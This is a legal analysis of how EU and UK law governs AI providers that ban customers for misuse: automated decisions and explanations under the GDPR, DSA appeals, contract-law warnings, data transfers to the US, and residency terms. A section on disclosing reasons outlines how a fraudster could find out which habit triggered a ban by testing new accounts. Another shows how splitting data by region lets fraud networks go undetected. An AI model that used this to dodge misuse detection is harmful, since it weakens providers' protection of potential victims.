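If the tester worked in London instead of Lyon, the provider could ban her automatically on the basis of legitimate interests. It would not need to show that the ban was necessary for her contract or that reviewing it first was impractical. She would have to rely on the appeal, which may come too late if her client's deadline is the next morning.

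British law lists certain "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention of crime, for which a company does not have to weigh its interest against the customer's. But if a company relies on one of these to process the data behind a significant decision, it may not leave that decision to software alone. A provider that relies on crime prevention in this way would need a person to decide on the ban, whereas one that carries out the ordinary balancing test could leave the ban to software.

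The British model is practical for large numbers of bans because it lets companies automate the first decision and reserve human review for people who object. This works only if banned customers notice the decision, understand it and appeal in time, and if the reviewer can still repair the damage. A company that serves both the UK and the EU cannot apply the British rules to everyone, because the EU GDPR protects its customers in the EU even if its offices are in London.

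## What must a sanctioned customer be told, and how can they appeal?

If software alone imposed a ban with significant effects, the customer can demand an explanation of how the software reached its decision. The explanation must be good enough for her to dispute the ban, so "you violated our usage policy" is not enough. Her routes of appeal depend more on the kind of service. Someone banned from a social network has several under the DSA, but a chatbot customer may have only the provider's own procedure, the regulators and the courts.

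Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a company that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must say so when it obtains a person's data. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for that person. Under Article 15, the person can ask for the same information later, together with a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to reply.

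OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* state that the company uses "automated systems and human review" against violations. If software alone decides some bans, that sentence would not satisfy Article 13 by itself, because customers cannot tell from it which decisions a person makes.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what a company must explain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

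An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the result.

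On 27 February 2025, the CJEU took a different approach and held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. CK had to be able to see which of her data the agency had used and how they led to the result. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much her score would have changed with different data. A company cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

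The court's reason was that people cannot effectively use their Article 22(3) right to contest certain automated decisions if they do not understand those decisions. The explanation must also concern the real decision, so Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the good score it had shown CK differed from the assessment that lost her the contract.

The agency had also relied on trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would expose a business secret, and the court rejected that rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

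An AI provider therefore cannot refuse disclosure simply by calling its detection methods confidential. If the tester in Lyon complains, the provider may have to show the Irish authority its classifier's instructions and thresholds. The CJEU did not say which interest should prevail. A sensible authority would probably let the provider keep the exact instructions secret but require it to disclose the rule it applied and the messages it relied on.

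### Explaining what a language model did

Dun & Bradstreet could list the factors in its score, but a language model that flags a conversation has no such list, and the reasons it gives are unreliable. A provider that passed those reasons on to the customer could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of explaining something other than the actual decision.

The provider can reliably explain which conversations and files the model processed, which rule the model was checking, which messages it flagged, how many flags lead to a ban and whether an employee took part.

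The provider can also follow the CJEU's suggestion and test how different data would have changed the result. Suppose the tester's conversation scored 0.94. The provider runs the classifier again without her question about avoiding detection, and the score falls to 0.40, so that question mattered a great deal. It then restores the question and removes her client's written permission, and the score stays at 0.94, which suggests that the permission had no effect. The test takes a few more runs of the model. The provider should repeat each run because a model's output can vary, and it has to keep the version that was in use on the day of the ban.

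Suppose the provider's system bans an account after three malware ratings in 30 days. The following notice would probably not meet the standard:

> We have closed your account because our systems detected activity that violates our usage policies. To protect our security measures, we cannot share further details.

This one probably would:

> Our software closed your account on 3 December because it rated three of your messages (copied below) as requests for malware. Three such ratings within 30 days lead to a permanent ban, and no employee was involved in the decision. The ratings did not take your client's permission into account. If you think they are wrong, you can reply with an explanation, and an employee will decide whether to reopen the account.

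After reading the first notice, the tester would not know which of several hundred messages had caused the problem, or whether a person had looked at any of them. The second notice lets her find the three messages and send the contract, without revealing the classifier's instructions or scores.

If an employee made the decision after a meaningful review, the right to an explanation of the logic may not apply, since the judgment concerned automated decisions. The tester could still ask for a copy of her data. In CK's case, the Court of Justice treated the credit profile the agency had created as part of the data CK could obtain. By the same reasoning, an AI customer can ask for her flags, her misuse score and any summary of her activity. The tester might then discover that the summary the employee read had left out her client's permission.

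Anthropic limits data exports by some banned customers, but those limits do not determine what the customers are entitled to receive under Article 15, because a company's export tool may cover less than the law requires.

### What the DSA adds

The DSA imposes more duties on some kinds of service than on others. Its rules on sanctions build up as follows.

| Rule | Services bound by it | What the user gets |
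|---|---|---|
| Clear terms (Article 14) | All intermediaries | A description of the rules and of how software and people enforce them |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | The facts, the rule applied, the role of software and the ways to appeal |
| Internal complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, except small companies | A free complaint for at least six months, which software may not decide alone |
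| Outside dispute bodies (Article 21) | Online platforms, except small companies | An independent but non-binding review |
| Suspension of repeat offenders (Article 23) | Online platforms, except small companies | A warning, an individual assessment and a time limit |

The statement of reasons is in some ways better for the customer than an explanation under the GDPR. She gets it without asking, whether a person or software made the decision, and however small the effect. But the duty covers only sanctions for information that the user supplied. It would cover a sanction for the tester's request for attack code, but not a ban for signing up from a country the provider does not serve.

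A private chat is not published, so the last three rules in the table probably do not apply to its provider, even if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is unsettled. ChatGPT has been designated as a very large search engine, but none of the extra duties this brings, as listed by Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, gives a banned user a right to complain.

By comparison, when X suspends a user's account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, the user can appeal internally. X's *Digital Services Act* page says the user can go to a certified dispute body instead, or do both. *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says that these bodies charge users nothing or a nominal fee and that users keep the right to go to court. A guide from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, says users can also complain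 to the national regulator.

These rights are weaker in practice than the table suggests. The dispute bodies' rulings do not bind companies, as Match Group's *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Dispute Resolution Options* notes for users of its dating services. The newspaper Dawn reported that Appeals Centre Europe had accused platforms of failing to cooperate and singled out YouTube for criticism. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits this route to services that the DSA classes as online platforms. A chatbot customer outside these rules therefore loses less than a reader of the DSA might expect, mainly the rule that software may not decide a complaint alone.

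That rule may apply to more than complaints. BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*, a law firm's summary of the EDPB's 2025 draft, says that qualified staff must also supervise the suspension of repeat offenders. Article 23 does not mention staff, but it requires the platform to consider how serious the violations were and, where possible, what the user intended, which would be hard to do properly without a person.

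### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Neither company's published procedure provides everything that Article 20 guarantees to users of a platform. Anthropic sets no deadline for answering an appeal and warns that replies may take longer than usual. Customers can dispute a warning by email. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review. This helps employees, who can rarely rely on Article 22 in that situation.

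OpenAI tells banned customers in Europe to appeal through its support service. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page lists an AI chat interface as the designated contact point for EU users, who can also call a US toll-free number. Article 12 of the DSA requires intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. The phone line could satisfy that rule if a person answers it.

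A chatbot may collect the tester's documents and pass them to an employee. But if the provider relies on the contract or consent exception to ban her automatically, a chatbot cannot reject her appeal, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles her to human intervention. She would keep that right if she appealed under the DSA, since the EDPB wrote in its 2025 draft that the DSA's rules on complaints and suspensions leave GDPR remedies intact.

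### Warnings and hearings under contract law

National contract law can require a warning before a ban, even when a person rather than an automated system makes the decision. On 29 July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on two cases in which Facebook had deleted users' posts as hate speech and temporarily restricted their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could prohibit legal posts, but held that it had to tell users about a deleted post at least afterwards and about a planned suspension beforehand. Facebook also had to give the reason, let the user respond and then decide again. Its terms did not guarantee any of this, so the court held the relevant clauses invalid and ordered the company to restore the posts.

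OpenAI promises "reasonable efforts" to notify customers before terminating their accounts. The stated purpose is to let them export their data, not answer the accusation. OpenAI need not give notice if it considers this inappropriate or expects further damage. A German court applying the Facebook standard would probably find this insufficient.

A court might not apply that standard, however. The Facebook judgments gave great weight to freedom of expression on a social network, and a banned chatbot customer can still publish what she likes. The court could also accept an immediate suspension in a dangerous case and require the hearing before the permanent ban. If it struck down the clause, the provider would have to rely on its statutory right to end a contract for good cause. German law normally requires a warning first when that cause is a breach of contract.

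The tester lives in France, where Article 1226 of the Civil Code sets a similar default. Except in urgent cases, a party that wants to end a contract because of a breach must first give the other side formal notice to fix it, and later state its reasons. The parties can agree on a stricter termination clause.

A freelancer in Lyon may not benefit from French contract law. OpenAI's European terms normally apply the law of the customer's country and let either side use the local courts, but an addendum for business use substitutes California law and the courts of San Francisco. The freelancer might therefore have to bring her contract claim in California, while a hobbyist in the same city could bring his at home. Her GDPR rights do not depend on that clause.

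### Businesses that sell through a platform

Regulation 2019/1150, known as the platform-to-business regulation, protects businesses that reach consumers through an online marketplace or app store. The platform must give specific reasons when it restricts a seller's account. It must also normally give 30 days' notice before it ends the service altogether, though not to a seller who has repeatedly broken the terms. Larger platforms must have an internal complaints procedure. Limited companies can use these rules, although they cannot invoke Article 22 of the GDPR.

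A developer who sells an app through a chatbot's own store could argue that the store is such a platform. The tester could not make that argument, because she buys a tool and finds her clients herself. The regulation also offers little to a developer who sells an app on his own website and uses the provider's model only to handle the app's requests, since the provider does not connect him with consumers.

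The Digital Omnibus, the reform that originally included a change to Article 22, would repeal the regulation and with it this limited protection. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a working paper of 30 March, reproduces a compromise text that still listed the regulation for repeal. The regulation remains in force unless the Parliament and Council adopt the repeal. Individuals would lose little, but a banned company would lose one of the few EU rules that entitle it to advance notice.

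### Do detailed reasons help offenders?

Providers have a good reason to say little, because a fraudster who learns exactly how the software caught him can change that and open another account. The CJEU did not address this risk in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerned trade secrets and other people's data. A provider could argue that the safety of potential victims is among the "rights and freedoms of others", which limit the right of access. The CJEU's procedure would then work well, with the provider giving the sensitive details to the authority or court and the rest to the customer.

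A provider could not refuse all disclosure on its own authority. Article 23 of the GDPR allows further restrictions, for instance to prevent crime, but only through EU or national legislation that defines their scope and contains safeguards.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Suppose a fraudster thinks that one of ten habits in his messages gave him away. He can open a new account, use only half of those habits and see whether the account stays open. If he keeps halving the list, he can identify the habit with at most four accounts. A detailed notice would save him at most those four accounts, which may cost him almost nothing. Secrecy harms the tester more, because she has only one account and cannot experiment with it.

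The calculation assumes that a single habit triggers a quick ban. A system that combines many weak signals over several weeks is much harder to work out by trial and error, so explaining it in full could do real damage.

But mistakes are hard to correct when customers aren't given reasons. If the tester doesn't know which messages caused the ban, she can't know that she needs to mention her client's permission. Some of Anthropic's reversals on appeal probably depended on facts that only the customer could supply.

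The tester and an offender mostly need different information. To defend herself, the tester needs to know the rule, the flagged messages, the consequence and software's role. An offender already has his own messages. He would gain more from the thresholds, the classifier's instructions and the technical signals that link accounts, which the provider can usually withhold.

Network bans are harder to explain, because the connection between accounts is the evidence. The provider could say that it linked the account to others banned for fraud, without saying how. A customer who shares an office internet connection with a fraudster could then at least point out the shared connection.

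In a few cases, a provider is justified in telling the customer less or in waiting to tell them. If a notice would warn a suspect about a police investigation, the provider should be able to delay the details, provided it has a legal basis. If a victim reported the customer, the EDPB's draft would allow a hosting service to reveal the victim's identity only where necessary, and only after telling the victim. The DSA requires no statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising, but this exception doesn't cover everyone a provider suspects of misuse, and providers should not extend it to them.

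### Complaints, court orders and damages

The tester can complain to the CNIL for free. A supervisory authority can order the provider to answer her request or give her a proper review, but it cannot award her damages. A decision may take years, as it did for the Uber drivers. If the authority does not deal with her complaint or tell her about its progress within three months, she can take the authority to court.

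She can also sue the provider directly in the courts where she lives under Article 79 of the GDPR, even if her contract specifies San Francisco courts. A court can order the provider to give her the explanation and her data, as the Amsterdam court did in Mekić's case against X. The GDPR does not expressly give courts the power to reopen an account, so it would help to add a contract claim and, if a deadline is near, to ask for an urgent interim order.

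Article 18 may help in the meantime. If she disputes the accuracy of a flag, the provider must generally restrict its use of that flag until it has checked. She could argue that the provider is not allowed to refuse her a new account because of the flag until then. The provider would reply that it needs the flag to protect other people, a purpose Article 18 allows.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the customer can claim compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a claimant must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused her damage, though the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

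Suppose a sanctioned customer pays $20 a month and loses a client worth €8,000. OpenAI's terms for business use exclude lost profits and limit its total liability to the previous 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so she could recover at most $240 under the contract. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and a court would probably not let it reduce compensation that the GDPR guarantees.

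Her main difficulty would be proving causation. The provider would argue that an employee who reviewed the case properly would have banned her too, so the lack of human review made no difference. Her client's written permission is good evidence against that. If the provider also refused to tell her which messages it had flagged, she can argue that, had she been told, she would have sent the permission on the first day and kept the client.

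Claims under the DSA are less certain. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for breaches, but Peers notes that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court alongside the regulators. Mekić won such a case against X in Amsterdam. The Commission can fine the largest services up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA, but users receive none of that money.

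## Must misuse data stay in Europe?

The GDPR allows companies to send personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if they meet certain conditions. These conditions apply to flags, misuse scores and summaries of a customer's activity, as they do to any other personal data. If the company meets them, an employee could decide the Lyon tester's appeal from San Francisco.

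A provider that hires American reviewers to keep its bans outside Article 22 therefore also needs a lawful way to show them the evidence.

### A European chat on an American screen

The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the EDPB defined it in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A transfer takes place when a company subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a different controller or processor in a country outside the EEA. The EDPB counts remote access as a transfer even if the data only appear on a screen, for example during technical support.

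Suppose the provider's Irish company stores the tester's chat in Dublin, and an employee of its American parent company opens it from San Francisco. The Irish company has transferred the chat to the United States. It also transfers the chat if the parent company's classifier processes it on American servers, even if no person looks at it.

Whether access counts as a transfer depends on the reviewer's employer as well as the reviewer's location. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employee of a Polish company opens its database while on a business trip outside Europe. This is not a transfer, because he is part of the company that already holds the data. A parent and its subsidiary, however, can be separate controllers or processors.

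| Who sees the tester's chat? | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|
| An employee of the Irish company, in Dublin | No |
| The same employee, on a business trip to New York | No |
| An employee of the American parent, in San Francisco | Yes |
| An outside moderation firm in India that the Irish company hires | Yes |
| An American authority to which the Irish company sends the chat | Yes |

Even without a transfer, the company remains responsible for the risks of handling data abroad, such as excessive access by a foreign government. According to the EDPB, a company may conclude that its employees cannot take their laptops to certain countries.

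Under this definition, if the tester typed her own details directly into the website of an American provider with no European company, there would be no transfer, because a person who provides her own data is not a controller or processor. The GDPR would still apply if the provider targeted customers in Europe. But if she pasted in a log file with the names of her client's employees, she might be handling those names as a controller or processor, and could then be making a transfer herself.

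### The lawful routes

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, whose members publicly commit to a set of privacy rules. If the provider's American parent has joined, the Irish company can send it the tester's flags much as it could send them to a company in France. The Irish company still needs a lawful basis for the monitoring itself.

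Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are model terms published by the Commission. Under these, the recipient promises to protect the data and to tell the sender about government demands for access. A contract cannot bind the recipient's government, though, so the sender must first assess whether the destination country's law and practice let the recipient keep its promises. If they don't, the sender must add more protection or stop the transfer.

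Extra protection is hard to design for misuse review. Encryption works well for stored backups if the key stays in Europe, but a reviewer has to see the tester's words in readable form. The Irish company could replace her name with a code and remove her client's name before an American colleague opens the chat. That would reduce the risk, but a long conversation about her work may still reveal who she is.

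Article 49 of the GDPR contains narrow exceptions, including ones for transfers necessary for a contract, for legal claims or for important reasons of public interest. None is a general exception for security data. The broadest one allows a transfer for a company's "compelling legitimate interests", but only if no other route is available, the transfer is not repetitive and it concerns a limited number of people. The company must also inform the supervisory authority and the people whose data it transfers.

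A provider might use that exception once to show an alarming conversation to a specialist in the United States, but could not use it to have American staff review a queue of flagged chats every day.

### How secure is the Data Privacy Framework?

The framework is in force, but the Court of Justice has struck down both of its predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court invalidated both because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. The Commission adopted the present framework in July 2023. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026.

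Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. The notice of his appeal, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Latombe argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing its judges leave it too dependent on the government, and that it is not a tribunal "previously established by law". The other two concern bulk collection of data by American intelligence agencies. He objects that the agencies need no prior approval from a judge or independent authority, and that the president can secretly update the list of permitted purposes.

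The appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026. The court has let Microsoft take part in support of the Commission, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

A second threat comes from the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the adequacy decision explicitly cites the agency's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. In response, the EDPB asked the European Commission in July 2026 to review the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy organisation noyb, predicts major consequences. Noyb's honorary chair, Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier frameworks, is preparing another challenge.

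Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they were not worried. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and that complaints pass through several other stages before reaching it. This is reassuring about everyday complaints but does not fully answer the legal objection, because Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisory authority, and the FTC could be effective without being independent.

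The two disputes would affect a provider differently. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission pointed out that the FTC ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and leaves other transfer tools untouched. If the framework fell for that reason alone, the provider could switch to standard contractual clauses. Latombe's case is about government access, which companies must also assess when they use the clauses. If he wins on bulk surveillance, a provider that switches to the clauses will have to explain why the same surveillance is acceptable under them.

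A careful provider would have the clauses ready anyway, since the Court of Justice allowed no grace period when it struck down the Privacy Shield. It would also know which misuse work it could move to European staff at short notice. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considered the framework politically fragile even before the FTC ruling.

### What Uber paid for a missing safeguard

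The complaint from French drivers that led to Uber's €825 million fine for automated deactivations had already led to two smaller fines. According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority (AP) fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million on 22 July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. The three fines total almost €1.125 billion.

Uber kept European drivers' data on American servers. The data included location, photos, payment details and identity documents, and in some cases criminal and medical records, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber* (2024). Uber stopped using standard contractual clauses in August 2021, when no adequacy decision for the United States was in force, and used no other transfer tool until it joined the Data Privacy Framework in November 2023.

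Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* summarises Uber's defences. One was that its American company was already directly subject to the GDPR, so the transfer rules added nothing. The AP replied that the two sets of rules complement each other. An American company can be bound by the GDPR and still have to obey American orders to hand over data.

Uber also argued that drivers had given their data directly to the American company. The AP found that Uber had collected the data through its Dutch company and then passed it on to the American one. An AI provider whose European customers sign up with an Irish company would probably lose the same argument. Finally, Uber relied on the Article 49 exceptions for contracts, but the AP said these were meant only for incidental transfers.

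Uber's best point is that the Commission had written its 2021 clauses for recipients that are not subject to the GDPR, and was still working on a version for recipients that are. A company in Uber's position could reasonably have been unsure which version to sign. Privacy Web's *Uber boete juridisch geneuzel of gebrekkige bescherming* quotes a commentator who expects the court to hold that Uber should have used some safeguard but that the fine was too high.

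The industry association CCIA Europe went further, calling it unrealistic to expect the world's busiest internet route to stop for three years while governments negotiated (Agence Europe's *Uber fined EUR290 million for illegally transferring personal data to United States*). But the AP fined Uber for continuing the transfers without any safeguard, not for failing to stop them, and Uber had used the clauses itself until August 2021.

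Uber's challenge was still pending in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Uber to Appeal €290 Million GDPR Fine* reports that the fine is suspended during the appeal, which can take up to four years.

A provider's misuse files resemble the most sensitive part of Uber's data, since they can contain suspicions of crime and details about health. The AP did not need to prove that anyone in America had misused the drivers' records, and an authority would not need to prove misuse of the tester's flags either.

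A company that signs the clauses can still be fined. Ireland imposed the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023, also for sending Europeans' data to the United States, as Sterling notes. Meta had used the clauses, but the Irish authority found that they did not deal with the risk of American surveillance. Meta is appealing.

### Laws that keep data at home, and contracts that promise to

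Companies often use "data localisation" to mean three different things. Transfer law sets conditions for sending data abroad. A true localisation law requires certain data to stay in a country or region. Data residency is a provider's commercial promise to keep a customer's data in a chosen place.

Russia has a general localisation law, which requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia. Some localisation laws cover only one sector. India's central bank, for example, requires payment companies to store payment data in India.

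Article 1 of the GDPR prevents member states from restricting the movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds, so France could not block the transfer of the tester's flags to Ireland on those grounds. But sector rules can restrict where data are stored. For example, France requires certified hosts of patient records to store them in the EEA. If the tester's client were a hospital and her log file contained patient data, the hospital would have to check whether those rules applied before letting her upload the file.

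A provider can break a data residency promise without breaking transfer law. Suppose it promises to store a customer's data in Frankfurt but keeps a backup in Texas under the Data Privacy Framework. The backup may comply with transfer law, but the provider has breached its contract. If it was acting as the customer's processor, it has probably also breached the GDPR, which lets a processor transfer data only on the customer's documented instructions.

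Conversely, a provider could store everything in Frankfurt, as promised, while a reviewer in the United States opens flagged chats with no lawful transfer tool in place.

Storing data in Europe also does not put it beyond the reach of American law. The EDPB discusses a Danish company that uses an EU processor with a foreign parent. There is no transfer as long as the data stay in the EU and nobody outside has access. If the processor hands data to a foreign authority on request, that is a transfer. If it does so against the customer's instructions, the processor also becomes a controller for that disclosure. The customer must consider this risk before signing the contract.

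### What OpenAI's residency terms leave out

OpenAI has offered some business customers data storage in Europe since February 2025, and in January 2026 it gave eligible customers the option of running its models there (OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025)). It applies different rules to safety data than to other data, and the rules vary by product.

The clearest exception applies to ChatGPT Business, a subscription for companies. Customers can choose the region where their prompts and replies are stored. But according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, abuse-monitoring logs stay in the United States whatever region the customer picks. If the customer picks a region outside the United States, OpenAI also temporarily keeps a copy of every prompt and reply in the United States for safety, abuse monitoring and enforcement.

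Suppose the design firm from the earlier example chooses European storage for its ChatGPT Business account. An employee's harmless question about a client's logo is still copied to the United States, although no classifier has flagged it. OpenAI tells customers about this, so it is not breaking its residency promise. But it needs a transfer tool for the copy, and it has to justify copying all conversations instead of only flagged ones.

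The terms for developers who use OpenAI's API give more protection. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier results. A developer who wants European storage must first get approval for one of four arrangements that change how OpenAI monitors abuse. The developer also pays 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

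| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and replies? | Can OpenAI's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified abuse monitoring | Left out of abuse logs | Only rare images or files that may show child abuse |
| Zero data retention | Left out of abuse logs, and some features stop storing them too | Only rare images or files that may show child abuse |
| Private retention | Kept in encrypted abuse logs | Not unless the law requires it, apart from possible child abuse images |
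| Safety retention | Kept if classifiers detect a possible violation | Yes |

OpenAI can impose safety retention for particular models on a customer that already has one of the first two arrangements. It must notify the customer in writing, and the measure must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. A French software firm could therefore choose zero data retention for its app and later learn that OpenAI's staff may read some of its users' flagged requests.

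OpenAI promises to both store and process data within its European region. In most other regions, including the United Kingdom and Japan, it promises only to store data there and may process requests elsewhere. The European promise still has two gaps that affect misuse data.

First, the residency promise does not cover "system data", meaning account details, metadata and usage data that contain none of the customer's content. OpenAI describes classifier results as metadata, so a misuse score of 0.94 that contains no text from the tester's chat seems to fall outside the promise. The score is still personal data, so the transfer rules apply to it anyway.

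Second, OpenAI promises to store content in the region to the extent that a feature needs to keep it to work. A feature doesn't need the copy of a flagged request that OpenAI keeps for investigation, so the promise, read literally, may not cover that copy. A firm that cares where such copies are stored should ask OpenAI to specify this in the contract.

OpenAI's API terms also do not state where its human reviewers work. A promise about where data is stored does not establish this, because a reviewer in California can read a file on a server in Frankfurt.

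ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organisations, and ChatGPT Edu, for schools and universities, have separate terms. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes keeping content in a region from running the model there, which is available only to eligible customers. The rule that a copy of every prompt is kept in the United States applies to ChatGPT Business, and OpenAI warns that its description does not cover any exceptions for Enterprise and Edu. The location of an organisation's misuse data may therefore change when it moves from one product to another.

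### Finding out where the reviewer is

A business that buys from Anthropic, Microsoft, Google or Amazon should ask its provider where abuse logs are stored, whether misuse scores count as customer content, and from which countries staff or contractors can open a flagged chat. It should also ask whether the provider can change the arrangement during an investigation, and whether it will give notice. These questions are necessary even if the price list offers "EU data residency", because that term doesn't settle any of them.

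The tester has less bargaining power, but the GDPR entitles her to some of the same information. Under Article 13, the provider must tell her if it intends to transfer her data outside the EEA, which safeguards it relies on and how she can get a copy of them. Under Article 15, she can ask who has received her data, including recipients in other countries. If the reply shows that the American parent company received her flagged messages, she can ask whether it was part of the Data Privacy Framework at the time or had signed the clauses.

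## What does dividing data by region do to misuse detection?

A provider that keeps each region's data apart can miss misuse that it could detect only by comparing accounts from different regions. How much it misses depends more on whether the details that connect the accounts can cross the border than on where it stores the chats.

### Thirty accounts in three regions

Suppose a fraud ring opens thirty accounts with one provider, ten each in Europe, North America and Asia. The provider's software raises an alert when it finds at least twenty accounts that seem to belong together. If all the data are in one store, the software counts thirty and raises the alert. If each region has its own store and copy of the software, each copy counts only ten, so none raises an alert.

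The provider could lower the threshold from twenty connected accounts to ten, but innocent accounts are often connected too. Students in one class share a network and an assignment, and a small firm may pay for all its accounts with one card. If Europe has 60 innocent groups of twenty or more accounts and 500 of ten or more, the lower threshold gives European reviewers 440 more innocent groups to check.

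Even when one region's software detects misuse, it finds only the accounts in that region. If 22 of the accounts were in Europe and four in each of the other two regions, the European software would raise an alert and the provider would close those 22. The other eight would stay open unless the European team could tell its colleagues what to look for.

Real networks can be much larger. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It counted 273 accounts in Zhipu's network, more than 1,500 in Xiaomi's, more than 3,500 in Alibaba's and 5,380 in Moonshot's.

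Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Spread evenly over its accounts, that is fewer than six per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. Zhipu's accounts averaged about 280 exchanges a day over a similar period, so checking accounts one at a time was more likely to catch them. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If one team could see only the accounts in Singapore and another only those in Japan, each would have seen a different part of the same network.

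In another case, an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that promised real people. At least 25,000 users talked to these fake profiles within two weeks. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025 (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). A network it banned later had links to Rybar, a Russian propaganda outlet, and wrote batches of short comments that accounts on X and Telegram then posted (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). A single such comment would give a reviewer little reason to act.

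These reports come from companies that want to keep the data, and they cover only networks the companies found. They are good evidence that linking accounts works, but nobody has measured how many of these networks regional storage would have hidden.

### What can the provider still compare?

| Arrangement | What the provider can compare across accounts | Who can read a flagged chat |
|---|---|---|
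| One global store | Chats and account details from everywhere | Any authorised reviewer, if the transfer is lawful |
| Regional stores with shared alerts | Chats within each region, and whatever the alerts contain | Reviewers in that region |
| Zero data retention | Account details and earlier flags, but no earlier chats | Nobody, unless the customer kept a copy |
| A model in the customer's own cloud | Only what the contract and the cloud company let through | Usually the customer or the cloud company |
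| Open weights | Nothing | Whoever runs the model |

To expose the fraud ring, the regions would also have to share signals too weak to trigger an alert, such as a group of ten linked accounts that falls below the threshold. Sharing alerts alone would not expose it, because no region raises an alert.

Microsoft's Azure service comes close to the regional model. Microsoft keeps a separate abuse-monitoring store in each geography where it offers a model, and the employees who review flagged material from deployments in the European Economic Area work there. This holds even if the customer lets Microsoft process requests anywhere in the world, because that choice does not move the stored data.

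When a customer of OpenAI's API chooses Europe as its data region, detection is affected mainly by the retention terms that come with that choice. Under two of the four arrangements available to these customers, OpenAI keeps almost no prompts or replies in its abuse logs, so it has almost nothing from Europe to compare with its American logs. It can still combine account details and usage data from all regions. If the thirty accounts shared a payment card, OpenAI could in principle find them without storing any chats.

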